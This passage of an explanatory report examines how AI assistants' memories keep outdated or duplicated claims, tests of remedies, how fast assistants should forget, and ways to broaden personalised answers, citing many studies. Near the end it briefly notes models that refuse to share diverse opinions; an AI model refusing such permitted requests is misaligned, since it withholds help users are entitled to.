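| 3 | Opposes the lanes (the correction) | 0.50 | Not a descendant | 0 |
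| 4 | Asked how lanes affect parking | 0.43 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| 5 | Goes on long bike rides | 0.39 | Not a descendant | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.91 and the weights to 2.95, so the echo density is about 0.65. If the system kept only the first of the three related records, still at rank 1 of five, the density would be 0.34.

Li and colleagues use three other measures. The reconsolidation resistance index combines how much of the old claim's share remains after a correction with how large that share is relative to the correction's share. Windowed echo persistence is the average echo density over the 30 later queries. The decision contamination effect measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer the final answer is to the old claim than to the correct one.

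The table gives the ranges across the four systems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers.

| Result | Stored once, or also read six times | Read and written back six times |
|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average echo density over 30 later queries | about 0.19 | 0.66–0.68 |
| System retrieved the correction | 100% | 69–80% |
| Final answer repeated the old claim | 0% | 20–23% |
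| Final answer was correct | 98% | 64–68% |

Reading the old answer repeatedly had no effect, but writing it back to memory more than doubled its share, and the excess lasted through all 30 later queries. Nothing in memory changed during those queries, so the result mainly shows that old records don't fade by themselves in these systems. It doesn't show what would happen over 30 days of ordinary use.

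The design also made a high echo density almost inevitable. Every retrieval in the third history led to a new record that repeated the exact question and the old answer. The competing records were filler, each with a statement that it contained no answer. Three of the four systems had echo densities identical to three decimal places in all 30 later queries, so the systems' agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations.

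The effect on answers is harder to judge because the planted answers came from other questions and often made no sense. For a question about a grandmother's gift, the old answer was "7 years" and the correct one was a necklace. A model can often reject an answer like that, so a plausible outdated one might mislead it more often. But when someone asked for a former surname and the system retrieved five copies of the old answer, "20", and no correction, the model repeated the old answer.

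### One record per source

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes what the answering model receives without deleting anything. It keeps one record per source, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to prefer verified facts. A final step checks the draft answer against those facts. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the answering model, and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

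These averages combine the read-only and write-back histories. Since 98% of DeepSeek's answers in the read-only histories were already correct, its accuracy in the write-back histories must have risen from 67% to at least 84%. The next table shows how each step affected DeepSeek's results across both.

| Steps in use | Correct answers | Repeated the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
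| One record per source | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Also exclude replaced records | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Also prefer verified facts | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Also check the draft answer | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Removing copies by itself lowered accuracy, probably because it also removed useful context. Most of the recovery came from directing the model to the verified correction, which contained the correct answer. When corrections were missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It also lowered accuracy on travel planning from 78.5% to 69.0%, because no answer had repeated an old claim and some of the excluded history was useful.

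The remedy also requires labels showing which records share a source, which the researchers supplied. Adding errors to the labels hardly affected accuracy, but a real assistant may have no labels. Inferring them later from the text is difficult. Metales and colleagues tested a standard detector of near-duplicate text on news articles. It matched 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals but none of the 600 versions that language models had rewritten. An assistant would do better to record each note's source when writing the note.

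Users face a similar problem when they try to remove a claim. OpenAI says that deleting a chat doesn't delete memories saved from it, so users have to delete both.

Merging the copies into one summary would avoid crowding, but it creates other problems. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a memory that keeps a conclusion but discards its source can't be properly corrected. If Ruth's assistant stores only "User needs 3,000 calories on ride days", it can't properly recalculate that figure if her rides turn out to be half as long as first estimated. Repeated rewriting can also add errors. In a test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent scored 43.2% when it repeatedly rewrote its memory and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its earlier work. Those memories were lessons about solving tasks, though, and facts about a person may survive summarizing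 better.

### Outdated memories without copies

A single outdated record can mislead a model. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the researchers replaced an irrelevant statement with an older version of the correct one, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, even though the newer version was always present. The older statements often matched real-world facts, while the newer ones contradicted them, so the models may have been relying partly on what they learned in training.

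People also don't always announce that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should infer that the user won't be cycling for a while. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 80% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held. When a request was based on the old fact, such as one for a bike maintenance plan, the model handled only 22% of cases correctly.

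The memory systems rarely connected new information to related old entries when storing it. One system, LightMem, often retrieved the old entry for comparison but marked it as needing an update only 3.3% of the time.

Memora, a test that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measures the use of outdated memories over longer periods. Language models simulated the conversations of ten invented professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. Over a quarter, each had about 2,000 sessions, and 37% of the memory operations updated or deleted something. The score rewards current information and penalizes outdated information:

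FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the share of all these facts, current and outdated, that are outdated. Suppose an answer for Ruth should reflect three current preferences and avoid two old ones. If it includes two of the current preferences and one of the old ones, MPA is 0.67, FAA is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, so the score is 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.47. A test that checked only for current facts would give 0.67.

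For six memory systems, the average penalty rose from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter, on a scale with a maximum of 300 across three tasks. As a share of the points earned for current facts, it rose from about 12% to 29%. Part of that rise may reflect the scoring, because λ increases if a longer history leaves more outdated facts to avoid. For models that received the conversations directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but only because the longer histories exceeded their input limit.

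Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors the researchers examined by hand. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography.

### How fast should an assistant forget?

A fair forgetting rate would match how quickly people change. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,554 interests through 30 days of social-media activity and found that 77% stayed strong, 13% faded, 8% emerged and about 1% were brief bursts. If interests kept fading at 13% a month, half would remain after five months and 19% after a year.

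That is probably too fast for most interests, since those that survive the first months are likely to be more durable. To protect privacy, the dataset's creators also pooled the activity of about ten similar people and drew each artificial user's history from the pool. This could hide changes in one person's tastes or create changes that nobody experienced.

No single rate would suit everything an assistant remembers anyway, because mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that an old fact is still true, B the benefit of using it if it is, and H the harm of using it if it isn't. Using the fact is worthwhile when

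p · B > (1 − p) · H, or p > H / (B + H)

For a taste in films, B and H may be about equal, so the assistant should stop relying on the claim once it is more likely false than true. For a peanut allergy, B is the danger avoided and H is the harm of excluding a few dishes needlessly. If B is 99 times H, the assistant should still act on the allergy when there is only a 2% chance that the user has it.

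The assistant also has to decide when to start counting. *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a forum post about OpenAI's help page, reports that ChatGPT considers recency and how often the user discusses a topic. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* describes how a memory of a sourdough starter moves down the list if the user hasn't mentioned it since June.

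But a user's silence about a preference is weak evidence that it has changed. Ruth has little reason to repeat that she is vegetarian to an assistant that already remembers it. Frequent mentions can also mislead, if she discusses cycling mainly because the assistant keeps bringing it up. The count should therefore start from the last time she gave independent evidence of the preference. If every retrieval or rewritten note restarted the count, the assistant would never forget the claims it used most.

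Current systems often act on outdated preferences. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, the rate of outdated answers ranged from 25.7% for GPT-5.5 with a written profile to 51.4% for the same model with Mem0. The profile may have done better because the model could edit or remove old entries as new activity came in, while Mem0 retrieved facts that were still on topic but no longer current.

No long study of real users has yet shown how much this affects people. Li and colleagues forced every write-back and don't estimate how often assistants write back in ordinary use. Memora's users are invented, and Jiang and colleagues cover only a month. Dash and colleagues used real histories of at least 90 days, but their measures don't separate a new memory from a repeat of an old one.

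Uddin and colleagues explain that following real users for months is expensive and requires consent, careful handling of private data, and manual records of how each person changes. Often only the user knows when a preference changed. Researchers could ask Ruth every month, but their questions might prompt her to correct her assistant's memory, and the study would then underestimate how long old claims normally last.

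## Making an assistant answer more broadly, and when not to

When Ruth asks about the weekend, her assistant selects some of her memories, writes an answer from them and shows her the result. Developers can broaden each of these steps, but selecting a wide range of memories doesn't help if the model writes about only one of them.

### Choosing memories

Fisher, Neville and Park (2026), in *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization*, propose giving the model whichever memories most reduce its uncertainty about the answer. Their method, RUMS, scores a set of memories S for a question x:

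U(S) = H(answer | x) − H(answer | x, S)

H is the Shannon entropy of the answers the model might write. RUMS estimates it by averaging the model's uncertainty about each next token across five sampled answers. If no set of memories scores above a threshold, the model gets no memories.

The threshold is the most useful part for avoiding over-personalization. The best available memories scored 0.12 on average for trivia questions and 0.50 for questions written to need personal information. In a test on 31 real user messages, the scores identified 92% of the messages that people thought would benefit from personal information and 96% of those they thought would not.

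For open-ended questions, however, this rule favours narrow answers. Suppose that without memory the model is equally likely to suggest a ride, a market, a museum or a pottery class, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The note "Goes on long bike rides" raises the chance of a ride to 85% and leaves 5% for each of the others, so entropy falls to 0.85 bits and the note scores 1.15. The note "Wants to try new things this year" leaves all four equally likely and scores 0. RUMS would select the first note and leave out the second, which best describes what Ruth wants.

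Fisher and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, lower uncertainty means a more useful answer. One assumption is that each user has a hidden target that determines the best response. That assumption is reasonable when a user asks "Where should I eat lunch?" and the model doesn't know the city, but less reasonable when Ruth hasn't made up her mind. The researchers acknowledge that preferences change and that a model's own answers can shape them.

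The effect on answers was also mixed. When Llama 70B answered artificial questions, a GPT-4 judge preferred answers that used the choices of a small model trained to imitate RUMS over those from every alternative. When GPT-4 answered real messages, the judge more often preferred answers written with all 50 profile items.

### Rewarding difference among memories

Another approach is to choose memories by maximal marginal relevance, which lowers a memory's score the more it resembles those already chosen. *DOVA* (2026), which describes a system for automating research, uses this rule with equal weight on relevance and difference.

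The rule removes duplicates but can let in irrelevant memories. Suppose the system has already chosen "Goes on long bike rides" for Ruth's question and is considering three more notes:

| Memory | Similarity to question | Similarity to chosen note | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for a 100-kilometre ride | 0.55 | 0.9 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyed a pottery video | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Mother spent a weekend in hospital | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

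The second cycling note comes last, as it should, but the hospital note comes first.

Feng and Fan (2026), in *Recall What Is Missing*, instead select memories by what each would add to those already chosen. Their method, MemPursuit, approximates the question's embedding with a weighted mix of the chosen memories' embeddings. At each step, it adds the memory that best matches the part the mix has not yet reproduced, then recalculates the weights. For a question about which of Deborah's family and friends had died, ordinary retrieval returned several records about her father and missed her friend Karlie. MemPursuit found records of her father, her mother and Karlie.

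The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about the LoCoMo conversations.

| Memories supplied | Ordinary retrieval | Maximal marginal relevance | MemPursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 74% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 79.6% | 83.3% | 85.1% |

These questions have correct answers, so the results show that varied memories help a model recall facts, not that they broaden its advice. MemPursuit also searches for memories that match the content of the question's embedding, and "What should I do this weekend?" doesn't suggest pottery.

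*CreaMem* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard. A language model decides which memory stores, such as work, daily life or interests, are relevant to a question. The system then takes the same number of candidates from each of those stores, so that fifty notes about cycling can't crowd out three about work.

Retrieving more memories only slightly reduces the loss of diversity. Without memory, the assistants gave about 3.6 distinct answers in ten. Tan and colleagues found that memory lowered this number by an average of 1.2 across four memory systems when the systems retrieved one memory, and by 1.0 when they retrieved 20. Adding 100 unrelated conversations to the user's history roughly halved the loss, probably because the systems then retrieved the preference less often. However, this also makes a memory less likely to appear when the user needs it.

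### Asking for several answers

Even without memory, models tend to repeat the same few answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people whose ratings train the models. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the more typical text. Training on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If four equally good answers start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and the power is 4, they end at about 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%.

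Their remedy is a prompt that asks for, say, five answers with a probability for each. This increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times, measured by mean pairwise distance. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
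| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the correct ones when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

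Asking for several answers, with or without probabilities, lowered the quality of creative writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less so in larger models. Having the model reason first eliminated this loss in the larger models and sometimes improved quality. On questions such as "Name a US state", almost all the answers remained correct.

None of these tests put a user's profile in the prompt. With a profile there, Ruth might ask for ten ideas and get ten bike rides. Tan and colleagues found that telling their memory systems to give diverse answers had little effect. Rephrasing the question ten ways made answers more varied both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained.

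### Training and re-ranking

Developers can also train for variety. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data, Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to the same request, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. The method in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores some of a model's layers to their state before alignment tuning. In three model families, this gave more varied answers to open-ended questions while keeping most of them correct, and it still helped when the prompt asked for probabilities.

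Re-ranking can be applied to one request at a time, whereas training changes the model for everyone, including people who want the usual answer. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) describes how a language model extracts key points from several articles, a determinantal point process chooses a varied set of them, and the model writes a summary from that set. The summaries covered the sources better, and the selection could take account of what a particular user wanted.

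An assistant could do the same for Ruth's weekend. It would first list 20 ideas without looking at her profile, then remove any that her diet or an injury rules out, and choose five that suit her and differ from one another. This order matters because, as PRISK showed, asking a model to reflect on a profile it has already seen recovers few of the missing options. The drawback is that Ruth has to wait while the assistant generates 20 ideas, though she sees only five. Some combinations of methods also don't work well. *DIVERGE* (2026), which tests web search for open-ended questions, reports unsatisfactory results from simply adding diversity prompts to ordinary retrieval.

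### What users can control

Ruth can switch memory off, but then the assistant forgets both that she cycles and that she is vegetarian. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a range of settings between a fresh start and close adherence to past work. Its system controlled reliance on memory better than ordinary prompts or hiding memories did.

She can also ask for something unfamiliar. "Nothing to do with cycling, but keep it vegetarian" is likely to work better than "be diverse", because it specifies what to ignore and what to keep. Someone who wants an instruction that applies to every conversation could adapt the cautious prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which tells the model to keep the user's personal life out of answers to factual questions.

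Or the assistant can ask, "Do you want your usual sort of weekend or something new?" Let p be the chance that its best guess is right, L the cost to Ruth of a wrong guess, and c the cost of an extra exchange. The question is worth asking when

(1 − p) · L > c

For a weekend plan, L is small because Ruth can reply "something new". A list with three familiar ideas and two unfamiliar ones would usually be better than asking her a question. When a wrong guess could injure someone, the assistant should ask even if it is fairly confident.

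### Three chatbots and twelve films

Zhou and colleagues tried to broaden people's choices by changing the explanations instead of the list. In the film experiment described earlier, 50 people heard from one chatbot that resembled them, and another 50 heard from three. One of the three matched the person's age and gender, one their taste in films, and one their personality.

| Average result | One chatbot | Three chatbots |
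|---|---|---|
| Perceived novelty (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.09 |
| Perceived diversity (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Perceived accuracy (out of 5) | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Rating of films (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Genre entropy of chosen films | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The researchers report significant increases in novelty and genre entropy and no significant change in the other three. The evidence for novelty is weaker than it looks. Their regression gives an effect of 1.5 points, but because of how they coded age, that figure applies to people younger than anyone in the study. The averages differ by only 0.37, which falls just short of significance in a simple test.

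It is also unclear whether individuals chose more widely. Zhou and colleagues describe the entropy score as a measure of the group's choices. When they calculated diversity for each person, they found no significant difference between the two versions.

Personality seemed to affect how people responded. With one chatbot, each extra point of conscientiousness (on a five-point scale) went with a 0.53-point higher accuracy rating, but this link disappeared with three chatbots. With three chatbots, each extra point of agreeableness went with a 0.45-point higher accuracy rating. Extraverts found the list less diverse than other people did when one chatbot explained it, but not when three did. Openness, the trait most obviously related to trying new things, had no significant effect.

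Zhou and colleagues suggest that conscientious people want an efficient answer and see several voices as indecision, while agreeable people see them as cooperation. These explanations are plausible but untested. The study checked five traits against five outcomes and found three significant differences between the versions, when chance alone would produce about one. The personality questionnaire had only two questions per trait. An assistant should ask Ruth how adventurous she is, if it can, rather than decide from this evidence.

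### Six requests

Variety is not always useful. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that less varied output is helpful when it means models write efficient code more often, but harmful when models refuse to share diverse opinions. Everyday requests also differ in whether variety helps.

| Request | Varied options? | Varied viewpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | No | No |
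| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Only after the warning | No |
| What should I do this weekend? | Yes | No |
| Should I change career? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the council build cycle lanes? | Sometimes | Yes |
| I've lost my job and can't face tomorrow | Not at first | No |

The product is 408 no matter who asks. A pupil might like to see a second method, but an assistant that gave different answers on different days would be broken.

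Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. An assistant asked about combining them should give this warning first and in the same way every time. It can then help by suggesting other painkillers to discuss with a pharmacist. Memory should make the answer more specific here. If the user asks only about ibuprofen, a stored note that they take warfarin may be the most important fact available, so a rule that keeps personal details out of factual answers must not exclude it.

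When Ruth wants ideas for the weekend, she doesn't need arguments for and against museums. A bad suggestion takes her a few seconds to read, and a good surprise might become a hobby.

A career choice needs both kinds of variety because mistakes can have serious consequences and people disagree about what makes work worthwhile. It also takes many conversations. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* points out that many methods for increasing variety start repeating ideas well before someone on a long search has learned enough to choose. An assistant should therefore still offer new ideas the tenth time someone asks. Once Ruth has chosen nursing, she needs details of courses, and another list of careers would distract her.

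Ruth mainly needs the strongest reasons for and against cycle lanes, whatever the assistant has guessed about her views. If she is drafting a proposal, other options also help, such as a route along a quieter street.

For someone in distress, a list of twelve coping techniques may be one more thing to deal with. The assistant should find out whether they are in danger, then suggest one or two next steps, such as calling a crisis line or someone they trust. Debating whether they are right to be upset would be cruel. But the assistant can still disagree in a short answer, and if they say that nobody would miss them, it should not go along with that. If the same person is looking for work a week later, they may need a wide range of options.

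### Objections to breadth

An assistant can make an answer broader without making it longer if it replaces similar options instead of adding new ones. In the earlier example, Ruth's five suggestions with memory included two bike rides only 0.1 apart. If a pottery class is 0.8 from each of the other four suggestions, replacing one of those rides, the coast ride, with the class raises the mean distance from 0.60 to 0.71. The news site NU.nl got slightly more clicks when it removed near-duplicates in this way.

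An assistant that presents several viewpoints risks false balance, so it should base the space it gives each claim on the evidence. Suggesting several options, such as museums to visit, doesn't carry this risk because a suggestion doesn't imply that anything is true.

The objection that broader answers are paternalistic is harder to answer. Ruth likes cycling and didn't ask the assistant to broaden her interests. One reply is that a narrow default also steers her, because it leaves out options like pottery without her asking, and she can't see what it has removed. That reply justifies offering an unfamiliar option, but not pressing it on her. If she asks for three bike rides, she should get three bike rides, and if she ignores pottery twice, the assistant should probably stop suggesting it. The case for breadth is stronger when a choice affects other people or is hard to reverse, but even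 then the assistant should say that it is adding something she didn't request.

Finally, developers could raise diversity scores by padding answers. In the earlier pool of 20 options, 12 were useful to Ruth. An assistant that listed all 20 would score 1 for both coverage and useful-item recall, although 8 of its suggestions would be useless to her. Limiting every answer to five options removes the reward for length, because each filler option then takes the place of a better one. An assistant could still choose five very different but useless options, so the evaluator also has to count how many of the five Ruth would consider.
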